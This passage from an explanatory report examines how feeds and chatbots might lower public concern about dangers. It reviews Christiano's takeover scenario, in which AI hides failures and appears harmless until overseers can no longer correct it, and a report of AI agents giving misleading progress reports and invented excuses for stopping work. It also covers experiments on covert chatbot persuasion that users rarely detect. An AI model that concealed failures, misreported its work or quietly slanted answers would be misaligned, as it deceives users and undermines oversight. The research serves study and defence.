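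Paywalls may also favour calm. Newspapers often charge readers for investigations, while companies publish their statements free. Klonick and DiResta also note that brands work to get their material into chatbots' answers. A chatbot might therefore find a manufacturer's reassurance more easily than a reporter's evidence against it. Klonick and DiResta give no figures for the effect of paywalls or crawler restrictions, so this is plausible but unproven.

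### When calm helps the AI system

The most worrying possibility is that AI systems themselves come to benefit from a public that isn't paying attention. *What failure looks like* (2019), an influential essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, starts from the gap between what people want and what they can easily measure. For example, counting reported crimes is easier than knowing how many crimes the police prevented, and reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty is easier than increasing their knowledge. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can try huge numbers of strategies for improving any measure.

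AI-run law enforcement, for example, might drive down complaints and make people report feeling safer. At first it could do this by preventing crime. Christiano argues that it would eventually do so by creating a false sense of security and hiding its failures. People could improve the measures for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to correct. This could happen even if the AI wanted nothing for itself, because its owners asked for fewer complaints and people don't complain about problems they don't know about.

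Christiano then considers AI systems that do seek influence. Training might produce them by accident, because it selects systems that perform well, and performing well is a good way to gain influence. As long as people could still shut them down, these systems would have strong reason to be useful and appear harmless, so people would have little to be alarmed about until late. Engineers could make matters worse by fixing every small failure, because this might prevent the medium-sized accidents that would otherwise alert people.

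The direct evidence for this is slight. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose reports on very hard tasks were often extremely misleading, and some that made up nonsensical excuses for stopping early. Other AI systems sometimes seemed to believe such reports and passed the errors on. A supervisor who relied on these reports would be too calm about how the work was going. But this is mainly one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded, and the author found it hard to tell whether the models believed their own excuses. Careless overselling could also explain the misleading reports, without any motive to keep supervisors calm.

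*Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a scheming AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, the pressure to serve people weakens. Culture has also been kept in check because ideas that badly harmed a community tended to disappear along with it. A habit of ignoring warnings would presumably be one example. Once AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves, a harmful idea depends less on the survival of the people who believe it.

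Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice the process and stop it. Companies that profit from replacing people could use the money to influence both public opinion and the state, through which people might resist. Growth could also be rapid and public services efficient while people were losing control, so the usual signs of trouble would be missing.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this scenario includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also reflect on what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and the expectation of powerful AI might cause upheaval before the technology arrives. This objection is serious where people can see the harm, as they did when China blocked Instagram, but it has less force against dampening, because people must learn that something is wrong before they can fight back. For years,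 about half of people believed that smoking was linked to lung cancer, even as the evidence grew.

Researchers also disagree about how long a falsely calm period could last. In the discussion below his essay, Christiano writes that people will most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they fail, he expects them to prevent the most overt failures for a while, and guesses that an open takeover might follow on the order of a year after things go wrong. The researcher Carl Shulman answers that such periods are unstable, because people with reasonably trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build better AI and to undo manipulation, such as by feeds designed to maximise clicks. If people had already lost the power to do that, Shulman expects them to lose almost all control.

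## Can the choice of what people see change how worried they are?

An AI system that favours calming material can reduce alarm only if its selection changes how people feel about a danger. Researchers have tested this on real audiences by hiding posts, reordering feeds and comparing television programmes. Most measured mood or political opinions rather than worry about a hazard, so their results are only indirect evidence about alarm. The closest case is a pair of Fox News programmes that gave conflicting accounts of Covid-19 as it began to spread in the United States.

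### Hiding emotional posts

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from users' feeds. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results for 689,003 people, including control groups. Some users saw fewer of their friends' negative posts, and others saw fewer of the positive ones. Software classed a post as negative if it contained at least one negative word, and as positive if it contained at least one positive word. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden when the user loaded the feed. The control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Users could still read the hidden posts on their friends' own pages.

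People who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more cheerfully. Out of every 10,000 words they posted, about 7 fewer were negative and 6 more were positive. Hiding positive posts had the opposite effect, with 10 fewer positive words and 4 more negative ones.

Researchers often compare effects across studies using the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within a group. A rise of 1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group to above 84% of it. The largest effects found on Facebook were 0.02 SD, which would move that person above about 51% of the group.

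Kramer and colleagues argue that tiny effects still matter on a site this large. But they counted positive and negative words rather than asking people how they felt, and a phrase such as "not worried" could count as negative. Some users may also have copied their friends' tone. The researchers doubt that copying explains the whole effect, because people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words.

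Nobody asked these users for specific consent. The researchers relied on Facebook's data use policy, which everyone accepts when opening an account. Users learned of the experiment only when the results came out in June 2014, more than two years after it took place. *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research* describes the public outcry that followed. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that the work might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

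In this case, a company changed the emotional tone of people's feeds without their finding out. It is weaker evidence that a large change would escape notice, because nobody could be expected to spot a difference of 7 words in 10,000 in their own writing.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. X played no part in the research.

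The effects appeared among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed. When the researchers moved some of them to the algorithmic feed, those people became more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other 3,759 people had already been using the algorithm, and switching it off for about half of them changed none of the political attitudes the researchers measured.

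| Difference from people who kept their original feed, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

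All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the last column are.

The accounts people follow help explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users started following them. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, so those activists would keep appearing after the user switched the algorithm off. To check this, Gauthier and colleagues examined what a chronological feed would have shown people who had been moved to the algorithm. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

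Traditional news organisations also supplied a smaller share of posts in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one (11% against 27%), while entertainment accounts supplied a larger share (52% against 42%). Switching the algorithm off brought back some of the news, at least among the 599 people who let the researchers record their feeds at the end, but people's opinions did not change.

A recommender changed how high people ranked inflation and crime, both of which people worry about. The survey asked them to rank policy areas, so when one rose another had to fall, much as Covid-19 crowded the opioid crisis out of the news. But a ranking can't show whether anyone became less worried about the issues that fell, because someone can move crime to the top of the list and still be just as worried about everything else.

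If a recommender led people to follow comedians instead of reporters, switching it off later might not bring the warnings back. Gauthier and colleagues did not test this directly by switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They inferred that its effects last from two different groups. People who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and were older and more often college-educated. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not rule out unmeasured ones, such as a stronger desire for control.

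The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 4.7-point change runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The change in attitudes seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. A different owner or year might have produced a different result.

X's algorithm changes many things about a feed at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the position of one kind of post in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during that year's presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the researchers' software moved them up or down. This changed people's affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other one. The method did not require X's cooperation. A company could use a language model in the same way to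 find posts about a drug's side effects and move them down.

### Why Meta's experiments found so little

The results from X seem to conflict with a set of larger experiments that Meta, Facebook's owner, ran with outside academics during the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. The users spent much less time on both sites. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half and the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Yet their polarization, knowledge of the news and participation in politics did not change detectably.

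Other experiments in the series had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Among 23,377 users, the share of such content fell from 54% to 36%, with no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

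One experiment came closer to dampening by removing reshared posts, which carry much of the political news on Facebook. Iyer reports that participants knew less about the news but their opinions stayed the same. The difference in knowledge was no longer clear once the researchers weighted the sample to resemble all Facebook users. A feed could therefore keep people less informed about a danger without changing their politics.

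The Meta and X results are more compatible than they look. Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes when they switched Meta's algorithm off for people who had been using it, and switching X's algorithm off had no effect either. Switching X's algorithm on didn't change people's party allegiance or affective polarization, but it did change their priorities and their opinions on current events, which are probably less fixed.

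The effects on X were also close to the smallest that the Meta studies could exclude. In the Facebook study, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight attitudes, and of 0.1 SD or more on seven of them. Switching on X's algorithm shifted policy priorities by 0.11 SD and a combined index of political attitudes by 0.12 SD. The Facebook study could have missed a slightly smaller effect, though most of its estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero.

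The Meta studies are a poor guide to a new danger for two reasons. News made up only 6.7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so even a big change to the feed affected little of the news people got. Most Americans had also heard a great deal about the candidates by autumn 2020. A single missing report may matter much more when few people have heard of a hazard.

For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues removed like-minded content rather than increasing it. They say that increasing it might have had a larger effect. This caveat matters more for flooding, which works by adding material, than for omission.

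### The feed that changed during the experiment

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) raised a different problem with the chronological-feed experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's normal feed to reduce misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues were using that feed as their comparison, and their article did not report the changes.

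In the experiment, the normal feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the original result.

A rough calculation suggests that without the emergency changes, the normal feed would have contained about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the normal feed contained 59.1 during the experiment. Without a 24% cut, it would have contained 59.1/0.76, or about 78. This assumes that the emergency changes caused the whole drop and did not affect the chronological feed. The two studies also defined untrustworthy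 content differently and covered periods that do not match exactly, so the true correction could be larger or smaller.

The dispute is mainly about what people saw, and it does not show that the feed changed their attitudes after all. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. But the episode shows how a company can make a whole category of news less visible across a site within weeks. Meta had a good reason to do this, but the same controls could make accurate warnings less visible, and the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes were still not public in 2024.

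### Two programmes, one virus

In early 2020, *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight* were the most-watched cable news programmes in the United States, with about four million viewers each. They aired back to back on Fox News, and a computer analysis of their 2019 transcripts found that they covered similar topics in similar ways.

Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity covered Covid-19 differently at first. Carlson began warning about the virus in late January and kept returning to it throughout February. Hannity mentioned it when the first American case appeared, then not again until the end of February. He then played it down and accused Democrats of using it as a political weapon. By mid-March both hosts were treating it as a serious threat. Hannity's viewers had therefore heard nothing about the virus from him for several weeks, and then been reassured for a shorter period, while the danger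 grew.

Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Opinions as Facts*, used this split as a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers divide people into groups. On 3 April 2020 they asked 1,045 Fox News viewers, all Republicans aged 55 or over, when they had first changed their behaviour because of the virus, for example by washing their hands more or cancelling a trip. Hannity's viewers had done so four to five days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's viewers three to four days earlier.

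Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring responsiveness, because both audiences faced the same growing danger and one reacted about a week later than the other. The survey alone cannot prove that the programmes caused the gap, because people may misremember dates, and those who did not want to believe in the virus may have preferred Hannity.

### Using the sunset to separate cause from taste

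Bursztyn and colleagues therefore looked for something that would affect which programme people watched but was unrelated to their views on the virus. Their main method combines the number of televisions on in an area during Hannity's hour, excluding those showing Fox, with Fox's popularity there at other times of the evening. Where many people like to watch television at that hour and Fox is popular, more of them will watch Hannity, whatever they think of either presenter.

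People's viewing habits could still be related to their health in some hidden way, so the researchers repeated the analysis using sunset times. Television viewing peaks, on average, about two and a half hours after dark. Carlson's programme started at 8 p.m. Eastern Time and Hannity's at 9 p.m., regardless of when the sun set locally. On 1 February 2020, the sun set at 5:19 p.m. in Philadelphia and at 6:05 p.m. in Louisville, Kentucky.

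Viewing therefore peaked at about 7:50 p.m. in Philadelphia but 8:35 p.m. in Louisville. By 9 p.m. it had been declining for over an hour in Philadelphia but only 25 minutes in Louisville, so Hannity had a larger potential audience in Louisville. The time of sunset should not affect whether people believe in a virus. If places where late sunsets favour Hannity also have more deaths, especially where Fox is popular, the programme is a likely cause.

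The two methods gave very similar results. According to the main one, areas where Hannity's audience relative to Carlson's was one standard deviation larger had 26% more Covid-19 deaths by 28 March, 38% more by 4 April and 33% more by 11 April, though the evidence for the last figure is weaker. The timing also fits an effect of coverage on behaviour, and then on cases and deaths. The gap in coverage was widest in mid-February, the gap in viewers' behaviour about two weeks later, and the gap in cases about two weeks after that. The difference in deaths followed after another two weeks.

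The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. In a simpler comparison of counties, adjusted for income, age, politics and many other characteristics, the difference was only 4% on 28 March and 9% on 11 April. Bursztyn and colleagues regard these figures as a plausible minimum. The estimates from their main method also shrank somewhat when they excluded each county until it had its first case. Because they compared the two programmes with each other, the figures cannot separate the harm done by Hannity's reassurance from the good done by Carlson's warnings.

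Carlson, who gave the earlier warning, was not generally reliable either. He later hosted a virologist who alleged that the Chinese Communist Party had made the virus as a weapon. A viewer who judged the two programmes by their general accuracy might not have picked the more useful one.

### Would viewers have noticed the gap?

Changing channels in February might not have alerted Hannity's viewers. He covered the virus less than other presenters did, but most American news programmes also gave it little time until late that month. Even experts such as Anthony Fauci, then head of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, suggested that the country would probably contain it.

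Many viewers also trust opinion programmes to tell them the facts. In December 2020, Bursztyn and colleagues asked about 1,000 regular viewers of Fox News or its liberal rival MSNBC to guess a statistic, such as the number of Covid-19 cases on a particular date. An accurate guess would win a gift card. Before guessing, each person could watch one clip from either an opinion programme or a straight news programme. About 75% of the Fox viewers and 60% of the MSNBC viewers chose opinion, and raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference.

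When asked, 70% of the Fox viewers and 57% of the MSNBC viewers rated an opinion programme at least as likely to contain the answer as either of the news programmes, although the news programmes covered these statistics more often. Some viewers may still have thought that no clip would help and picked the most entertaining one.

Seeing a different selection of news can show people what their usual source leaves out. For *The manifold effects of partisan media on viewers' beliefs and attitudes*, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN during September 2020. The viewers' attitudes about Covid-19 changed, and they became more likely to agree that Fox would not cover a mistake by Donald Trump. Evidently, they had not fully allowed for such omissions when they watched only Fox.

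However, these viewers were paid $15 an hour to watch CNN, and few people will check what their usual source leaves out without being paid. Switching sources also helps only if the second source makes different choices about what to cover. If the same AI systems selected the news for every channel and feed, people would learn much less by switching.

### How much a small shift matters

The practical importance of a small effect, such as 0.12 SD, depends on how many people are close to acting. Suppose that 20% of a country's 100 million adults are worried enough about a danger to do something about it, and that worry follows a bell curve. If everyone's worry fell by 0.12 SD, about the size of the shift in political attitudes on X, the share would drop to roughly 17%, or 3 million fewer people. A fall of 0.02 SD, as in Facebook's emotion experiment, would reduce it to 19.4%, or about 600,000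 fewer people. These figures are illustrative, since neither study measured worry about a danger.

Each person who fails to act during a flash flood may be in danger. If a political demand such as stricter rules on cigarettes loses 3 million of its 20 million supporters, the loss might change nothing, or it might decide a close vote.

The feed experiments could also underestimate what would happen if a company changed everyone's feed. When researchers alter one person's feed, that person can still get a warning from friends, television and newspapers, which stay as they were. Iyer notes that people on Facebook's chronological feed still saw posts from friends who were using the algorithm. Friends who had missed a warning themselves could not have passed it on. Nyhan and colleagues say that their three-month study cannot capture effects that build up over years.

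There is little sign that choosing what people see works better for lowering worry than for raising it, or the reverse. Hiding negative posts on Facebook had about as large an effect as hiding positive ones, and Carlson's viewers were early by almost as many days as Hannity's were late. Whoever controls a feed could probably raise concern about as easily as lower it, if people are paying similar attention.

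Even a temporary effect can do lasting harm when the danger grows quickly. Hannity's viewers were only days behind, and the two programmes agreed by mid-March. But Bursztyn and colleagues cite an estimate that starting measures such as social distancing and stay-at-home orders one week sooner could have prevented about half of the early Covid-19 deaths in the United States.

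## Can a chatbot lower concern without its users noticing?

A feed can only choose from what others have published, whereas a chatbot writes an answer for each user. One hidden instruction like Grok's could soften every answer about a danger. Researchers have tested such instructions on thousands of people, though mostly to change their opinions about policy rather than to calm their worries.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

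The most realistic test took place in the summer of 2026. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied stealth persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Stealth persuasion means arguing for a position while people use a product for ordinary purposes, without telling them. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups.

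For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of these people used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. The rest used an ordinary version. At the end, about 510 of the ordinary version's users had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about UBI.

The chatbot had a hidden instruction to add one or two sentences for or against UBI when subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty came up, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into talk about work and money.

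Eight weeks with the quiet chatbot moved people's views 0.034 SD towards its side, an effect only just distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. The quiet chatbot changed support for paying every adult $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the open one changed it by 21.

The effect was small partly because UBI seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the treated group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story and some suggested questions to everyone's home page. Still, 40% of the group never encountered it. The chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of conversations, or roughly twice per person in eight weeks, and it hedged some of those mentions so heavily that it hardly argued for anything.

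The rarity of the chatbot's arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive an argument was 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as others, but they did not change their minds more. Weekly surveys also didn't show the effect building up over time, which is a worry with a product that people use every day.

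A passing remark is probably just a weak form of persuasion. The sentences that named UBI had a median total of 54 words in a quiet conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that didn't have to be inconspicuous. In the first experiment, they moved people's agreement with policy statements by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, while elite competitive debaters managed about 8. An AI limited to the length and speed of the debaters' messages did no better than coached debaters, so much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could tell someone who was already listening.

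### What the users noticed

Users of the quiet chatbot rated it 0.128 SD more likely to be "trying to persuade" them, and 0.120 SD more biased, than users of the ordinary version rated theirs. They were also 0.113 SD less willing both to keep using it and to recommend it to a friend. But they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. After the open conversation, the gaps were far larger, at 1.55 SD for trying to persuade and 1.28 SD for bias.

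These are differences between group averages, so they do not prove that any particular user knew what was going on. The 0.128 SD difference equals 0.131 points on a five-point scale. That could mean that 13% of users moved up one point, for example from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree", while the rest noticed nothing. It could also mean that about 3% moved from one end of the scale to the other.

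If we picked one user of each version at random, and ratings follow a bell curve, the user of the quiet chatbot would give the higher rating for persuasion only about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. For the open conversation, the figure would be about 86. Users of the quiet chatbot therefore could not have worked out which version they had from a vague suspicion. The survey also had no question about what the chatbot was trying to persuade people of, so some of the suspicious users may never have thought of UBI.

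The survey may also have made people more alert. It included direct questions about persuasion, and the participants had agreed at the start to a study that might show them persuasive material. Most users of commercial chatbots never get such questions. Velez and colleagues added these questions late and treat the results as exploratory.

The results are still a problem for a company that hopes to influence people secretly. Relative to how much it changed people's minds, the quiet chatbot was about as noticeable as the open one. With both, perceived persuasion rose roughly four times as much as attitudes changed, though the quiet chatbot's ratio is imprecise because its effect on attitudes is so uncertain. Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting a larger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and that either would be easier to detect.

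A shopping experiment suggests that this trade-off can be much more favourable to the company. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time on the search page and 61.2% with a chatbot that tried to steer them. Only 22.3% of that chatbot's users reported any bias.

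When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, people chose sponsored books 40.7% of the time and 14.6% reported bias. Hiding them roughly halved the extra sales but left little for users to notice. The researchers' figures imply that 10% to 12% of people reported bias even when the search page or chatbot listed sponsored books first without any sales talk, so 14.6% is not far above that baseline.

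The chatbot in the bookshop never had to wait for a chance to bring up books, because everyone had come to talk about them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a danger is serious has also already raised the subject.

### A rosier view of social media

Before the UBI experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a shorter test that is closer to dampening because it concerned worry about a technology. From 21 to 29 July 2026, they randomly assigned 4,423 participants to a chatbot with one of two hidden instructions, which applied only when a user brought up social media. Under the first, the chatbot was to argue that social media is good for mental health, avoid volunteering any harms, and steer web searches towards favourable evidence. If a user mentioned a harm, it was to acknowledge it briefly and return to the benefits. Under the second, it was to give benefits and harms roughly equal weight.

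This time the researchers paid participants to discuss the subject, which largely removed the exposure problem. Among the 2,922 people who answered that week's survey, those with the rosier chatbot were 0.168 SD more favourable to social media on a set of five questions. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, and it then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several weeks. About nine weeks after the test, it had fallen to 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

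The answers to the separate questions show which beliefs changed. A negative number means people who used the rosier chatbot agreed less with the statement than people who used the balanced one.

| Statement | During the test | Three weeks later | About nine weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much social media harms young people's mental health | −0.183 SD | −0.130 SD | −0.032 SD |
| Scientists agree that it harms mental health | −0.187 SD | −0.082 SD | −0.065 SD |
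| It does more good than harm to mental health | +0.072 SD | +0.047 SD | +0.006 SD |
| It helps people stay connected | +0.048 SD | −0.020 SD | −0.023 SD |
| Under-16s should not be allowed to use it | −0.045 SD | −0.063 SD | −0.002 SD |

The chatbot mainly weakened people's belief that social media is harmful, and did much less to convince them of its benefits. It also made them less likely to think that scientists agree about the harm, an impression that tobacco companies had worked for years to create about cigarettes. That change remained at about 0.1 SD for eight weeks. Support for keeping children under 16 off social media did not change measurably, so the test shows that people perceived less risk but doesn't show that they became less willing to demand action.

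If worry in general fell as far as this index moved, 0.168 SD, the number of adults worried enough to act in the imaginary country of 100 million adults would drop from 20 million to about 15.6 million. At the level measured nine weeks later, it would be back up to 19.3 million. A real company could continue for longer than nine days.

Velez and colleagues did not preregister this test. They compared the rosier chatbot with a deliberately balanced one rather than an ordinary one, so some of the gap could come from the balanced chatbot telling people about harms they had not considered. Their account of the test includes no figures on whether users noticed the slant. The evidence about social media did not change during those nine days, so the test can't show whether the rosier chatbot made its users less responsive to a growing danger.

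### Words that users made their own

Writing assistants can influence people less visibly, by suggesting how to finish their sentences. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had set up to favour one side.

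Afterwards, 45% of the people whose assistant had praised social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. Only 10% of users noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it shared their opinion, while 30% noticed when it disagreed with them. People who are already calm about a danger would therefore find it hardest to recognise reassurance as slanted.

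Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, went further with 2,582 people and somewhat newer models. Participants in one experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those in the other, whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant's users moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, this happened across all the topics, two of which are technologies that many people fear.

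Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the users called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them. Yet *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of users in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions. Another group read the same arguments as a plain list before writing, and their attitudes shifted less than those of the assistant's users. Writing alongside the suggestions evidently had an effect that reading them did not, but the experiments weren't designed to explain it. They also measured attitudes only straight after the task, so the effect may have faded as the one about social media did.

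### Warnings work in some experiments

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the assistant if they knew it was biased. They warned some participants beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither made a difference.

Warnings did help against chatbots that argued openly. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 participants that AI systems can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. The participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds about housing or another political topic. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take gave no detectable extra protection.

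The difference probably arises because people can argue with a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, told some of their 2,144 participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. In the conversations that followed, people who had received the strongest version of this message wrote and argued more, and changed their minds 28% less than people who had received no message. Someone who lets a writing assistant finish their sentence has nobody to argue with, and the result looks like their own opinion. But the experiments also used different topics and models, so this explanation is not certain.

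Distrust has a cost too. The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was correcting economic misconceptions, so the people who resisted it were more likely to stay wrong. If a chatbot were giving an accurate warning about a drug or a flood, an accusation of bias could make that warning less effective. A company or politician who wanted the public to stay calm might find this easier than changing the chatbot. (Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI after their more neutral warning, which suggests that the wording matters.)

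### Why the studies disagree on noticing

The experiments asked people about bias in different ways, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

| Experiment | Effect of the slant | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, quiet chatbot | 0.034 SD | Rated it 0.128 SD more "trying to persuade" than an ordinary chatbot |
| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | 0.36 SD | Rated it 1.55 SD more "trying to persuade" than a chatbot on a neutral topic |
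| Salvi and colleagues, chatbot told to hide its aim | 40.7% chose sponsored books, against 22.4% using search | 14.6% reported bias |
| Jakesch and colleagues | About 0.2 SD | 10% found it unbalanced if they agreed with it, 30% if they disagreed |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Almost half a point on a five-point scale | About three-quarters found it balanced |

Velez and colleagues compared average ratings, which can reveal a slight rise in suspicion across a thousand people even when nearly all of them would say nothing was wrong. The writing experiments counted how many users objected to the suggestions. Their control groups wrote without an assistant, so nobody knows how many people would have called a neutral assistant unbalanced. In both kinds of experiment, a large majority can miss a slant while average suspicion rises slightly.

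Longer use may also have helped users of the quiet chatbot spot a pattern. They each held about 65 conversations over eight weeks, and a second or third mention of UBI might stand out even if the first did not. People in the writing experiments had only one short essay.

But the biggest difference is probably how well the slanted material fitted the conversation. A remark about UBI is slightly odd in a chat about a household budget, and Grok's comments about South Africa were very odd in a reply about baseball, whereas someone writing about social media expects to see arguments about it. A soothing answer to a question about a danger would also be on topic, so the low rates of noticing in the writing and shopping experiments are probably the better guide to whether people would notice dampening.

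### Doubt and selective truth

A chatbot may be able to dampen concern just by making people less sure that a danger is real. Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, tested whether GPT-4 could change how confidently people held their views on issues such as housing and immigration. After a three-round conversation, it lowered people's confidence more reliably than it raised it. Confidence fell by about 4 percentage points on average, and the effect was still there 10 to 21 days later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an account of the research with 1,968 participants, reports no evidence of strengthening.

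This resembles the tobacco companies' strategy of creating a controversy instead of trying to prove that smoking was safe. But the effect doesn't inherently favour calm, because a chatbot could equally make someone less confident that a danger is imaginary. Reducing confidence helps whoever benefits from indecision, which is often the company or government that would have to pay when a danger calls for expensive action.

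A chatbot that had to tell the truth could still mislead people, but less effectively. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The theories were nearly always false.

The first of four experiments used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. It raised belief in the theories by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for them, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against them. Users considered the misleading version no more biased than the accurate one, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the misleading version. The standard GPT-4o gave similar results.

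The researchers then told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments. It debunked theories about as well as before, but its effect when promoting them fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead. The remaining effect came largely from true statements used misleadingly, such as suggestive facts without their context.

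A rule against false statements might protect people less from unjustified reassurance than from conspiracy theories. The evidence that chemtrails are a plot is thin, so a chatbot limited to true statements has little to support that claim. The evidence on social media and mental health is mixed, so a chatbot could reassure users without saying anything false by citing only the many genuine studies that report small effects or none.

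In these experiments, when the chatbot admitted having misled people and rebutted its false claims one by one, their belief in the theories fell below where it had started. This is encouraging, but someone first has to discover the problem and tell the users. An answer that misled only by leaving things out is also harder to rebut.

Whether a chatbot obeys an instruction to mislead depends on its developer. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the theories when told to, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them. A developer could therefore build in some resistance to misuse by others, but that offers little protection against the developer itself.

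### When the user brings the worry

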